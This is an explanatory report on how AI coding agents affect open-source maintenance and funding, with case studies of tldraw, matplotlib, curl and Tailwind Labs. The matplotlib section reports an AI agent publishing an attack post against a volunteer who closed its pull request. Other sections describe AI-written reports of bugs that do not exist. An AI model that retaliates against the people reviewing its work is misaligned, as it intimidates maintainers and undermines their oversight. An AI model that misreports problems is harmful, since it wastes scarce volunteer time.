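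The model's assumption about maintenance is more questionable. AI makes packages easier to write, but τ, which includes upkeep, stays the same. If AI cut τ by 70% as well, developers would share as many packages as before. They would write fewer packages and publish a larger proportion of them, so the average quality of shared packages would be a third lower, but users would be as well off as without AI.

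The assumption that the number of users is fixed also matters. AI lets people build software who could not do so before, and some of them may read documentation or buy a course. If 70% of users chose AI, it would take 3.3 times as many users to keep the total reward constant. Growth on that scale is possible, but at Tailwind visits fell even though the number of users tripled.

Finally, users lose only if θ is larger than σ, that is, if people switch more readily between using a package directly and using it through AI than between different packages. If σ were larger, users would gain from AI even with fewer packages. It is plausible that θ is larger, since both ways of using a package run the same code, but the console market is a poor guide to σ for software libraries.

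Koren and colleagues acknowledge that their model also leaves out teams, companies selling business software, and the distinction between a visible product like Tailwind CSS and a tiny component that few people know they depend on.

### What happened to supply in 2026

Developers have not started sharing fewer packages. Malo and colleagues measured the average yearly growth in new packages on the main registries for the programming languages Python and Rust:

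| Registry | Before ChatGPT | December 2022 to January 2025 | From February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | 26% | 1% | 23% |
| crates.io (Rust) | 39% | 19% | 123% |

Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. The acceleration remained when Malo and colleagues removed short-lived entries, for instance by counting a Python project only if it had a second release within 90 days.

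The rise appears to be even faster for Python. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, reports in *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* that PyPI, Python's package index, gained 130,000 packages in 2025 and was adding nearly 900 a day in 2026, about two and a half times the 2025 rate.

Staltz counted new npm packages with at least 100 downloads a week, a threshold meant to exclude fakes and dead projects. The number created each month rose from about 3,000 in mid-2025 to more than 10,000 in 2026. The filter is weak because automated builds can easily produce 100 downloads. Staltz also works for a company that sells package scanning.

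AI seems to have written many of the new npm packages. Staltz looked for em dashes, a rough sign of AI writing, in the packages' introductory files. In late 2025, about 5% of some 40,000 new packages a month had them. By May 2026, 30% of about 100,000 did. The number with em dashes thus rose from about 2,000 a month to 30,000, which accounts for nearly half of the total growth. AI may have helped with many of the others too, since not every AI-written file has an em dash.

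So supply has grown, although it shrinks in the long-run version of the model. Growth was slow in 2023 and 2024, when chatbots could already answer developers' questions but couldn't yet build much. Perhaps lost attention discouraged people first and cheaper development encouraged them later, which is the opposite of the order in the paper. But other changes in the software industry could also explain the slowdown.

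More packages do not necessarily mean more useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They found that successive AI tools had together raised the number of code changes developers saved by 180%, but the number of projects rose by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. Across four app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. This looks like the short-run case, in which developers build more for the same users.

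Some of the new software already has little support. In a small sample of open-source alternatives to commercial products, Malo and colleagues found that projects created after ChatGPT's release had a median of 4 contributors, compared with 167 for older projects. The older projects have had years longer to attract contributors, so age probably explains part of the gap.

Figures on abandoned software also need careful interpretation. LeadDev's *AI-generated abandonware is hollowing out open source* (2026) cites an audit of 947 commercial programs by the security company Black Duck. In 93% of them, the auditors found components with no development in the past two years. A program with hundreds of components counts toward that figure even if only one is inactive, and some inactive components, such as a forty-line utility that works, may not need any changes.

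A better question is whether anyone would respond to a problem. Nesbitt (2026), in *Weekend at Bernie's*, checked the 5,874 code repositories behind the most heavily used packages on sixteen registries. He called a project dead if its owner had archived it, or if people had reported problems or proposed changes in the past year and no maintainer had responded.

| Status in May 2026 | Share of repositories |
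|---|---|
| Active | 48.8% |
| Dormant, but someone still responds | 20.2% |
| Dead | 12.1% |
| Unknown, because nobody has tried | 18.9% |

These figures show how fragile open source is, but not that AI made it fragile, since some of the dead projects had been inactive for years. Repeating the count in 2027 would be a good test of whether AI is driving maintainers away.

### People who work for nothing

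The most common reply to Danjou is that most maintainers never earned anything from open source. *Old man yells claude*, a response to the panic after the layoffs by the software consultancy madewithlove, compares programmers to painters and rock bands, most of whom keep working without pay. It describes Tailwind's full-time team as an exception and points out that the framework still had more than 330 contributors.

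Danjou agrees that maintainers never worked only for money, a point he says Koren's paper leaves out. "A lot of open source ran on ego," he writes, meaning it as a compliment. But he thinks AI takes away recognition too, because maintainers get no credit or thanks when their code reaches people through an assistant. He cites Michael Still, who maintained a set of image tools, pngtools, for 25 years and could name little he got in return besides "the occasional dopamine hit".

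The evidence on whether people still contribute to open-source projects is mixed. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compared projects before and after they adopted AI tools and found slightly more contributors afterward. *Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026) examined how coding agents affect a project's human contributors. It found that newcomer participation fell by 3.7 percentage points immediately after adoption, according to a summary in *The Agent Ecosystem Impact Report* (2026). Both results can be true if existing contributors become more active. The loss of newcomers would matter more in the long run because projects draw their future maintainers from them.

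Exciting projects still attract outside contributors. In the autumn of 2026, a group began using AI to rebuild Photoshop, Excel and ten other commercial programs as open source. Malo and colleagues found that within 12 days, 2,075 outsiders had reported problems and 876 had proposed changes. By the project's own assessment, the programs were typically about half ready for real work.

Enthusiasm explains why people start projects better than it explains why they answer bug reports ten years later. Unpaid work will probably keep producing new software, but it is a less reliable way to maintain old software. Nesbitt found 156 dormant repositories where only one person with the power to make changes had done anything in the past year. He writes that each would be dead if that person left.

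### Cheaper maintenance

One objection to the model is that it assumes τ stays fixed, whereas a maintainer needs less reward to continue if AI does most of the upkeep. Danjou says that AI reduces the work needed throughout a program's life, including bug fixes. He uses this to argue that developers will write their own version of a library instead of sharing one, but it also makes the shared version easier to maintain.

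Avery Pennarun, who runs the networking company Tailscale, thinks AI could remove the tedious part of a maintainer's job. In *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (2026), the transcript of a panel discussion, he says that AI is at least as good at reviewing code as at writing it. An AI reviewer could send a proposed change back for repairs several times, and the maintainer would look only at the result and decide whether it belonged in the project. He concedes that few maintainers have set this up. AI review also might not keep up with the large number of AI-written contributions.

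The other panelist, Bailey Pumfleet, runs the scheduling company Cal.com, which had closed its source code in April. He said that different models gave different reviews of the same change, so he could not reliably tell whether his program was secure. AI was also making it easier for attackers to find flaws in public code. Cal.com's decision reduced the supply of open source, but Pumfleet blamed security, not a loss of attention or income. ITPro's *Will AI ring the death knell for open source?* lists Cal.com alongside Tailwind, although the two companies had quite different problems.

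Measured use of AI in maintenance is low but growing quickly. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) found that developers declared using AI in 0.48% of code changes to heavily used packages in August 2025 and 5.32% in July 2026. The true share is higher because many developers don't declare their use of AI.

There is less evidence that projects have become easier to run. *From Conversation to Contribution* found no lasting gain in productivity after projects adopted AI. People opened fewer issues (reports of bugs or requests for features), but those issues took longer to resolve. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, said in *Who Cleans Up After the Vibe Coding Party* that AI models are "much better at finding the problems" than at fixing them. These findings are based on tools that were already becoming outdated by late 2026, and better tools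 could quickly change the result.

After a fix is written, someone still has to approve and publish it. Among the dead and dormant packages in Nesbitt's count, 1,414 had only one account that could publish a new version. An agent can write a fix in minutes, but it won't reach users if the owner of that account has lost the password. Some of the dead projects already had a working fix waiting for approval.

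The most serious objection to the model is that upkeep may also become cheaper, but the evidence for this is still thin. The cost of upkeep would have to fall about as much as the reward has, and nobody has shown a saving of that size.

### AI tools still need libraries

madewithlove also argues that AI companies can't afford to let open source die. Claude Code can produce a phone app from one request because it builds on Expo, a free toolkit with about 1,700 contributors. When Google changes Android, Expo's contributors fix the problem once and every app can install the update. If an agent had written each app from scratch, a single change could break all of them in different ways.

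Koren also says that AI depends on open source, but he draws a gloomier conclusion. "You cannot just freeze the current state of OSS and live off of that," he told 404 Media, as SlashGear's *Looks Like Vibe Coding Is Just As Problematic As Everyone Thought* reports. Companies that need open source don't necessarily pay for it. They needed OpenSSL long before Heartbleed, and few of them gave it any money.

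The dependence may also be weakening. In February 2026, Cloudflare announced that one developer had rewritten Next.js in a week using $1,100 worth of AI tokens, Gergely Orosz reports in *The Pulse*. A company that can do this has less reason to pay the original's maintainers. But Cloudflare had a finished, popular design to copy, and a week's work doesn't show how much its version will cost to maintain.

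Hackaday also notes that when AI tools do rely on libraries, they tend to use those that were common in their training data. This helps established projects keep their users but makes it harder for new projects to find any. 404 Media's *Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source Software, Researchers Argue* raises the question of who will produce the next Linux if the maintainers of small projects give up.

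A new project can still catch on, as shadcn/ui did, but shadcn/ui was already popular with human developers before coding agents became common. A library that starts in 2026 may have to get coding agents to use it first. Staltz is less worried, and thinks the packages AI chooses are mostly better than the ones people would pick.

### Companies that can afford to pay

The last common reply is that businesses will pay for the software they rely on. madewithlove is convinced they would like to, if they can partner with an important supplier rather than take out dozens of small subscriptions. Tailwind's sponsors fit this description, at least after the layoffs made the news.

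Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 survey that put companies' total spending on open source at $7.7 billion a year, most of it in employees' time. An employer that pays a developer to maintain a package doesn't care whether other people read the documentation, so AI threatens this support much less than it threatened Tailwind Labs. Where most maintainers are on a company's payroll, the model's 84% target may already be within reach, but Koren and colleagues think many parts of open source fall well short of it.

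Donations don't consistently increase development work, either, according to earlier research cited in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026). The sums may have been too small to replace the income from a job, or maintainers may have spent them on something else, such as hosting.

Selling extra features to businesses could also become harder. The venture investor Konstantin Vinogradov told LeadDev that coding agents might threaten even companies that give away a basic product and charge for the full version, because customers could build the missing parts themselves. In a McKinsey survey that Malo and colleagues cite, 32% of respondents said their organization had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The survey didn't measure how much money this involved, and US companies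 were still spending a growing share of their software budgets on ready-made products in 2025.

Heavier use also raises costs for the registries that deliver packages. Developers downloaded components from four large registries 9.8 trillion times in 2025, according to a count by the security company Sonatype reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*. OpenSSF estimates that commercial use costs registries millions of dollars a year in servers, network capacity and staff. Registries can at least see which companies download the most and ask them to contribute.

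Most maintainers can't do that, and AI makes it harder for companies to sponsor projects voluntarily. Sanity's staff knew that they used Tailwind CSS and could decide to sponsor it. When an agent chooses a date picker that relies on five smaller packages, the company may never learn who it would need to pay.

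## AI-generated pull requests and the work they make for maintainers

On January 15, 2026, a week after the argument over Tailwind's llms.txt file died down, the drawing toolkit tldraw announced that it would automatically close pull requests from outsiders because AI tools were generating too many bad ones. Open Source Ready's *Death by a Thousand AI Pull Requests* treated the two stories as parts of one crisis. AI coding assistants were a cause of both, since they had cut the income that paid Tailwind's maintainers and were giving maintainers elsewhere more to review. Amanda Brock of OpenUK told LeadDev that low-quality AI output, or "slop", was adding to the risk of burnout among maintainers, who had never had much support.

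Tailwind Labs didn't blame AI-generated contributions for its troubles. The dispute over Quantizor's pull request was about documentation, and Wathan said he closed it because of lost visits and lack of time.

### Five minutes to write, half an hour to review

To review a pull request, a maintainer has to work out whether the problem exists, whether the change fixes it, and whether the change fits the rest of the code. If she merges the change, she also has to keep it working. Before AI, writing a change usually took longer than reviewing it, which limited the number of pull requests and showed that the author cared. An AI agent can now write a plausible change in minutes.

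Suppose a small project gets 10 pull requests a week and half are worth merging. The maintainer spends half an hour on each, and would need four hours to write a typical change herself. Then AI agents arrive and the project gets 40 a week. The maintainer has an agent too, so she can now make and check the same change in one hour. The time she saves by accepting outside work is

**useful changes × her time to make one – all pull requests × her time to review one**

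| Per week | Before AI | Many AI changes, mostly bad | Many AI changes, half of them good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Worth merging | 5 | 8 | 20 |
| Hours spent reviewing | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Hours to make the useful changes herself | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| Hours saved | 15 | –12 | 0 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a project might stop accepting outside pull requests. In the middle case, the maintainer gains 12 hours a week by rejecting them all unread. With better contributions, reviewing no longer loses her time overall, but she still has to find 20 hours a week for it instead of five.

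The example assumes she would have made all the useful changes anyway. A contribution is worth more if it fixes a fault she didn't know about, or if its author becomes a maintainer.

### tldraw closes to outsiders

The pull requests that tldraw received looked good and passed its automated tests, and the team merged some of them. Then Steve Ruiz, who runs the company, noticed odd patterns. Contributors ignored the project's template and abandoned large changes without signing the legal agreement that tldraw requires. Some had opened dozens of pull requests across dozens of projects. Ruiz (2026) adds in *Stay away from my trash!* that another drawing tool, Excalidraw, received more than twice as many pull requests in the last quarter of 2025 as in the quarter before.

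Ruiz was partly to blame for some of the worst pull requests. He had written a command that made Claude Code expand his hasty notes into full bug reports, and when a note was too vague, Claude sometimes described a bug that didn't exist. In the past nobody would have acted on such a poor report, but these looked professional. Strangers gave them to their own agents and sent back fixes for imaginary problems, which Ruiz described as "AI doing both sides of the work".

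He doesn't object to AI-written code, and expects his team to use AI. His argument is close to the middle column of the table. If code is easy to write and bad work looks like good work, he argues, an outsider's code is probably worth "less than zero". He still values discussion with outsiders. Years earlier he had sent Excalidraw some new arrowheads, and the maintainers closed his pull request and told him to open an issue first. They went through several rounds of design work before agreeing on what to build. He thinks the design work would take just as much care with AI, and writing the final code would be "almost ceremonial".

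According to its *Contributing* page, tldraw still did not accept external contributions in November 2026 and invited people to report bugs and request features instead. tldraw employs staff to write its code, so it could do without outside contributors more easily than a project that finds its future maintainers among them.

Ruiz had planned to refuse outside code at least until GitHub gave projects better control over who could contribute. By mid-February, GitHub had added an option to disable pull requests entirely, according to *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* (Geerling, 2026). Jeff Geerling, who manages more than 300 open-source projects, had seen more AI slop in them, though he gave no count. He expected more and more projects to disable pull requests. Doing so blocks good pull requests along with bad ones, and it doesn't stop bad bug reports.

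Geerling also thought AI models had plateaued at writing code, but by April, reports to the data-transfer tool curl had begun to prove him wrong.

### matplotlib and the beginner's task

The volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a charting library for Python, label some easy tasks "good first issue" and reserve them for first-time contributors. In February 2026, an AI agent using the account crabby-rathbun opened pull request 31132 to complete one of these tasks, a small speed improvement. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the pull request. The agent responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

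Shambaugh had spent more time describing the task and measuring the possible speed gain than he would have needed to make the change himself. In his follow-up post, he explains that he did this to teach a newcomer, and that the effort is wasted on an agent. By the measure in the table, matplotlib deliberately loses time on beginners' code because some beginners may stay. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they wouldn't have merged the change from a person either.

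The agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment, according to a later post by Shambaugh, copied on Longterm Wiki. The operator had left the agent running for six days after it published the attack. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Such a dispute can take up far more of a volunteer's time than the half hour in the example, but this was an extreme case. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* describes a more typical problem, the "tidal wave" of AI-generated code that had already reached the project, some of which people had copied from a chatbot and submitted themselves.

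matplotlib already required a human to be involved in every contribution. By June 2026, Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* barred agents from opening pull requests, filing issues or commenting. It asked contributors to disclose any use of AI, and warned that maintainers would close AI-generated solutions to beginner tasks. People could still use AI to understand the code or get ideas, but not to solve a problem they couldn't have solved without it.

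That last rule is hard to enforce, since a maintainer can't see what a contributor would have managed alone. Other Python projects have considered similar limits. In *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy by disallowing writing code using AI*, a discussion among developers of the scientific library SciPy, a participant quoted the policy of mypy, a tool that checks Python code for errors. The policy is neutral about AI in general, but mypy's maintainers close pull requests from new contributors if AI wrote most of the code, because they want people who will learn the code and stay.

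### curl: from false reports to too many real ones

At curl, which Daniel Stenberg leads, the trouble began with reports of security flaws. The project used to run a bug bounty, which paid people for finding such flaws. A maintainer can close a dubious pull request without harming anyone, but has to check every plausible security report in case it is true.

The share of vulnerability reports that described a real flaw fell from 15% to 5%, according to Geerling, so the team had to read about 20 reports to find one real flaw, up from about seven. In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) showed an AI-written report that described a crash that never happened and blamed a function that did not exist.

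Stenberg first tried milder measures, which he described in a talk covered by the Linux news site LWN. He made people declare whether they had used AI, but they answered honestly for only three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough, and curl ended the bounty at the end of January 2026. AI was still useful when people used it carefully. According to a news report quoted in Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes.

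Then the false reports nearly disappeared. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April 22 the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to 15% or 16%, although almost every report now involved AI. Ending the bug bounty payments may have discouraged some people, but in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* Stenberg mainly credits better tools. His informal poll supports this explanation, because people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, confirmed the same trend, and those projects can't all have ended a bug bounty that winter.

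The improvement in the reports made the workload heavier, because good reports take hours or days to assess, while false ones had been quicker to dismiss. In May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In *The pressure*, Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg saying that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time.

The curl team stopped accepting security reports for all of July. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He had feared a backlog when curl reopened, but only seven reports came in during the first week of August, and one was a real vulnerability.

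But in October he spent a week dealing with about ten new reports a day. If each took only four hours to assess, that would be 40 hours of work a day, enough for five full-time people. In response, curl began handling all but the most serious reports in public from October 26, so that more people could help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) acknowledges that this gives attackers a little longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. He accepted the risk because the main maintainers were close to their limit.

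A batch of findings from Anthropic shows what the newer reports are like. curl had asked to join the company's free scanning service for open-source projects, and on November 5 it received 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
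| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the findings, 91% identified a real problem, but only 11% were the kind of problem the scanner reported. The one completely wrong finding recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Some of the suggested fixes were almost right, but more often a person had to study an overlong report and write the fix. Thirteen days later, 11 of the bugs were still unresolved. No user had ever run into most of them, and Stenberg said he might leave the program if the findings stayed this trivial. When another 25 arrived in early December, the team put them off until after its next release.

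### A record number of contributors

AI has also helped curl find people to do the work. In *Daniel's week* for November 21, 2026, Stenberg reported that the project had merged code from more than 200 people that year, beating its previous record with over a month to go. Five newcomers had made at least ten changes each. He thought many of the newcomers were getting help from AI. The public reports gave them things to fix, and some volunteers worked on obscure bugs that other people's AI tools had found.

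This weakens the case for shutting outsiders out. It also contrasts with *Augmentation with Dilution*, which found that newcomer participation falls when projects adopt coding agents. The evidence from curl covers only one project, which had unusual publicity in 2026, so it can't overturn a study of many projects. But it shows that AI can bring in contributors who stay long enough to be useful.

Not all of these pull requests were good. In *Daniel's week* for October 24, 2026, Stenberg complained about people who pasted in an AI's "word salad" instead of talking to the maintainers, and suspected that some didn't understand the code they were submitting. curl now lets each contributor have only two pull requests open at a time, whether or not they use AI, so someone whose agent writes 20 changes in an afternoon can't send them all for review at once. Unlike matplotlib's rules, this limit doesn't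 depend on anyone detecting or admitting the use of AI.

In December, Stenberg still approved every contribution by hand, with help from AI review bots, and spent more time on reviews than before. He wrote in his November newsletter that this was a good use of his time because the project gained developers.

SciPy's developers noticed a similar change. In *Proposal for SciPy to adopt the same AI policy as SymPy*, one of them argued for a policy partly because bad pull requests were increasing and partly because AI tools had improved so much. The developer said the tools had gone within a year from "very hit and miss" to mostly correct on easy and medium tasks, though a person still had to check everything.

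### How many agent-written pull requests get merged?

The cases above are mostly accounts by maintainers with a problem to describe. Twist and Zhang's study, which found that agents rarely add new libraries, gives a broader picture. Projects merged 72.5% of the 26,760 agent-written pull requests it covered.

| Language | Projects | Pull requests | Average per project | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
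| Go | 242 | 10,107 | 42 | 82.7% |
| Python | 530 | 7,190 | 14 | 76.1% |
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 840 | 7,480 | 9 | 59.2% |
| C# | 220 | 1,983 | 9 | 57.8% |

This merge rate is much higher than Ruiz's account would suggest, but the two probably describe different things. Twist and Zhang did not separate strangers' changes from those that a project's own developers had asked an agent to make. Go projects averaged 42 changes each, which suggests that some teams used agents routinely, and developers are likely to merge work they requested themselves. Go also makes up over a third of the sample, and weighting all four languages equally would give a merge rate of 69%.

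The sample ends in November 2025, before the better models of 2026, and covers only projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. Twist and Zhang did not compare the agents with human contributors, measure how long reviews took, or examine why projects turned changes down. Some of the unmerged 27.5% may still have been waiting for a decision. Projects merged only 57% of the pull requests that added a new library, perhaps because reviewers were wary of code that brought in more software to maintain, or because those changes were larger.

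The 72.5% is therefore good evidence that agents can write code that projects want, but whether maintainers should accept such code from strangers depends on how much time they spend on the rest.

### Maintainers with agents of their own

Wathan's experience with Tailwind CSS supports the view that agents work best for someone who already knows the project. The framework is so mature that most changes add a new set of utility classes modeled on an existing set. He told Pragmatic AI that he could request these changes and matching tests from his phone and get a pull request about ten minutes later that looked "exactly like I would have written it". This tedious work had always been at the bottom of his list.

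Wathan could review such a change quickly because he had decided what it should do and knew the pattern it had to follow. A stranger with the same agent could produce the same code, but Wathan would first have to find out what the stranger wanted and whether Tailwind CSS needed it.

He also thought it would be easy to build a bot to sort incoming bug reports, which Tailwind Labs had always struggled to do. The bot could check whether a report included a way to reproduce the fault, and whether it described a bug or belonged in the discussion forum. He hadn't built it at the time.

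Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, used Claude to work through Bun's backlog of issues. He predicted that AI would do almost all the maintenance on some open-source projects by the end of 2026. Anthropic had just bought Bun, so he had a reason to promote Claude. Glauber Costa, who runs the database company Turso, was more cautious. He told Open Source Ready that AI suits work that is easy to verify, such as fixing a bug in a feature whose behavior people have already agreed on. His team used AI to open almost 30 issues about one kind of risky code, and closed some after a person found the code was correct.

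Avery Pennarun of Tailscale said in *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* that a model that has just written faulty code will often find the mistakes if someone clears its memory of the task and asks it to review the code. He proposed that an AI reviewer return strangers' pull requests for repairs before a maintainer sees them.

This would put much of the effort back on contributors. Suppose that, in the middle column of the earlier table, the AI reviewer stops 28 of the 32 bad pull requests and passes all eight good ones. The maintainer then reviews 12 in six hours instead of 40 in 20, and accepting outside work saves her two hours a week instead of adding 12 hours to her work. The scheme depends on the AI reviewer being accurate. If it also wrongly stops half the good pull requests, she reviews eight in four hours and saves no time.

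Geerling rejects the idea for software that could cause harm if it broke, and says he wouldn't run important applications on AI code that no person had reviewed. Anthropic's findings for curl give him some support, since the problems the scanner flagged were usually real but its severity ratings were unreliable.

AI review may also reduce later work by finding faults before users or attackers do. A commenter on Stenberg's April post said developers of the traffic-management program HAProxy were clearing out minor bugs, some more than ten years old. The commenter found the work exhausting but expected fewer bug reports and emergency releases afterward. curl had not reached that point by December 5, when *Daniel's week* listed 19 confirmed vulnerabilities to publish with the next release.

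## February to August 2026: Tailwind Labs and others look for new income

By March, sponsors were covering Tailwind Labs' expenses, but Wathan still wanted a product to sell. He told Pragmatic AI that it had always felt more stable to solve a real problem and charge for it directly. Max Corbani, who invests in open-source projects, told LeadDev that he hoped the sponsorship would continue, "but you might want to own your destiny."

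The company's answer was ui.sh, a paid set of instructions that help coding agents design better interfaces.

### From templates to instructions

Wathan's earlier plans were closer to what he already sold. In *What we're building right now*, an episode of the podcast Adam's Morning Walk from that winter, he described rebuilding Tailwind Plus as a series of "kits", each in its own visual style. Until then, all the components had to share one style, so when it went out of fashion the team faced redoing hundreds of them. Within a kit, the team could give one page header several sets of colors and fonts and list each version in the catalog as a separate design. He had also prototyped a visual editor in which a developer could click on a pair of buttons and swap them for an email sign-up form.

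In the same episode he wondered what would happen if a language model built pages from these components instead of writing raw code. It couldn't make a bad button if it had to take one from the catalog. With ui.sh he dropped the catalog and tried to improve the code that agents write. He told Startups for the Rest of Us that the idea was to take what the company had learned about building interfaces and "teach the robots how to do that".

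### What ui.sh contained

A skill is a set of written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. By September 2026, ui.sh's *Agent skills for interface builders* listed nine skills. The main one, "design", covers color, spacing, typography and accessibility.

The developer who asked her agent for a pricing table in 2025 could now put "/design" in front of the same request. According to ui.sh's *Design*, her agent would follow the skill's rules, build the table with the components already in her project, and check it at different screen sizes. The rules steer agents away from purple color schemes, gradient-colored text and needless boxes, which had become signs of AI design. If she added "/ideas", she would get several versions to compare in her browser.

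The other skills do narrower jobs, such as adding a dark mode, adapting a page for phones or tidying Tailwind classes. One turns a screenshot into a page's basic structure but leaves out the styling because, according to ui.sh's *Changelog*, AI was "still pretty bad" at producing finished code from screenshots.

At first, agents got the skills from a server that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and information. A developer installed ui.sh with a token, a private code that came with her license. Her agent could then list the server's instructions and fetch the ones it needed, and the server checked the token before sending them.

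Tailwind Labs later dropped the server and had developers install the skills on their own computers. The server was one more thing that could break, and many customers hadn't known what to do with the single "/ui" command that originally covered everything. Separate skills could also use features that only some models have, such as image generation.

Wathan had rejected subscriptions for Tailwind Plus partly because people could download everything and cancel, and the change brought back that problem. A customer who stops paying can lose access to a server, but she can probably keep using her local copies, though without updates.

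### Price and demand

The early version of ui.sh cost $120 a year for individuals and businesses with revenue under $250,000, and $300 a year for larger businesses, according to Sahan's review, *ui.sh*. Companies that wanted to build ui.sh into their own products could negotiate a price. Tailwind Plus cost a one-time $299 for individuals and $979 for teams. An individual would have to subscribe to ui.sh for about two and a half years to pay as much, and a team paying $300 a year for more than three. To earn as much as Tailwind Plus, ui.sh therefore needed customers to stay subscribed that long, or it needed many more customers.

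Tailwind Insiders also cost $120 and already included Wathan's AGENTS.md rules for coding agents. According to Tailwind CSS's *Become a Tailwind Insider*, members may not share those rules and lose access when they leave. Tailwind Labs had therefore been selling instructions for agents, on a small scale, since the summer of 2025.

*ui.sh*, a guide for a group called LearnAI, dates the first invitations to around March 2026. This is consistent with the changelog, which lists the first release before its April entry. Access was still by invitation when Sahan wrote the review, and Wathan warned early users that the product was "uncomfortably early".

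Some people paid. Tailwind Labs added user accounts mainly to help teams with commercial licenses share access, and in September Wathan promised existing ui.sh customers that they would keep theirs. But the company published no sales figures, so it could have sold anywhere from a few dozen licenses to thousands.

The results of a competitor, TypeUI, suggest how hard this market was. TypeUI also sells design skills for agents. Its founder, Zoltan Szogyenyi, reported 10,000 users and recurring revenue of about 2,500 a month, or 0.25 per user, without naming the currency. If he meant dollars, that would have paid for about 2% of Tailwind Labs' original team. Wathan was much better known and might have done better.

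### Did ui.sh avoid the two earlier losses?

Tailwind Labs had lost visits to its documentation and sales to people who could generate their own components. Wathan wanted the next product to "swim downstream", so that the company would gain when more people used AI.

ui.sh worked inside the agent, so a customer could use it every day and renew it every year without opening the documentation. She still had to hear about it once. Wathan could reach people through X, his podcast and the Discord chat community where he let in early users, but these were the kinds of marketing he had neglected while the documentation brought in customers.

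Developers who had stopped buying templates were also possible customers for ui.sh, since it was useful only to people with a coding agent. But the product was worth paying for only while agents designed badly without it. Sahan expected AI companies to build such design rules into their models once the rules became widely known. Sahan sells a rival product, Tailkits UI, but the objection is a good one, because better models had already made Tailwind Plus less necessary and further improvement could do the same to ui.sh.

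Free competition was also a problem again. The component library daisyUI has a free skill for the same coding agents, described in its documentation. The skill teaches an agent to use daisyUI's components rather than to design in general, but that may be enough for someone who only wants a decent page.

### Charging agents for access

Other companies also charge for access through MCP. daisyUI's *How to design UI with Claude Code* recommends either the free skill or a server called Blueprint, which requires a license key and supplies component details as the agent needs them. Uno Platform, a toolkit for building apps with Microsoft's .NET software, offers one MCP server for free. Its $39-a-month plan adds a connection that lets an agent read the state of a running app.

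Uno Platform can sell agents access to the state of a running app because they can't get that from their training data. Tailwind Labs could not have charged much for a server that only explained its utility classes, because models could already use most of them and the documentation was free. It had to sell advice that models didn't already follow, as it did with ui.sh.

Charging for each documentation request is a simpler version of the same idea. Cloudflare announced such a system, Pay Per Crawl, in July 2025. A website's owner sets a price, and an AI company must agree to pay it before its program can read a page. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the owner.

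Charging agents for access could work for a news site that publishes new articles every day. It suits a styling framework badly, because "px-4" means the same thing it did last year and a model that has learned it doesn't need to look it up again. For a newer class, an agent could read the framework's own code, which comes with every install. Charging might also push agents toward other frameworks or lead them to write outdated Tailwind code.

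### Paid placement in AI answers

An AI assistant could show Tailwind Plus to developers who no longer see it in the documentation. Someone had suggested this by May 2024 in *Show HN*, a Hacker News discussion of LangCSS, an AI assistant for Tailwind. The assistant would design pages with Tailwind Labs' commercial components and link to where to buy them, and Tailwind Labs would pay it a commission on each sale.

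But the assistant's users want a finished page. If it can write a passable pricing table for free, showing them a request for $299 makes it a worse assistant, and a rival that doesn't show one will look better.

Tailwind Labs could instead buy ordinary advertisements. The hosts of a podcast summarized in *Episode 17* expected ads or paid mentions to appear in AI answers, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. Here the money goes from Tailwind Labs to the AI company. In the invented example used earlier for the documentation funnel, one visit in 2,000 led to a $299 sale, so a visit was worth

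**$299 / 2,000 = $0.15**

If people who clicked on an ad for components bought as rarely as people checking a class name, any ad that cost more than 15 cents a click would lose money. People who click on such an ad are more likely to buy, and if one in 100 bought, the company could pay up to $2.99 a click. But it used to reach these people for free, and ads would not win back buyers who now generate their own components.

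### Open core and hosting

Grafana Labs offers a free basic version and a paid fuller one, a model known as open core. Only a small minority of its users pay, but that could still be as many as 250,000 customers. Jeffrey Paul of the digital agency Fueled told LeadDev that Drupal and Linux also succeeded this way. Linux, at least, doesn't fit the term well, because its core is entirely free and companies mostly profit from it by selling support and services.

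Tailwind CSS has no obvious part that Tailwind Labs could reserve for paying users. If the company sold extra utility classes, anyone could define the same styling by hand, and AI coding agents would produce code that worked for paying users and broke for everyone else. Tailwind Plus was already a paid layer on top of a free core, and AI and shadcn/ui undercut it.

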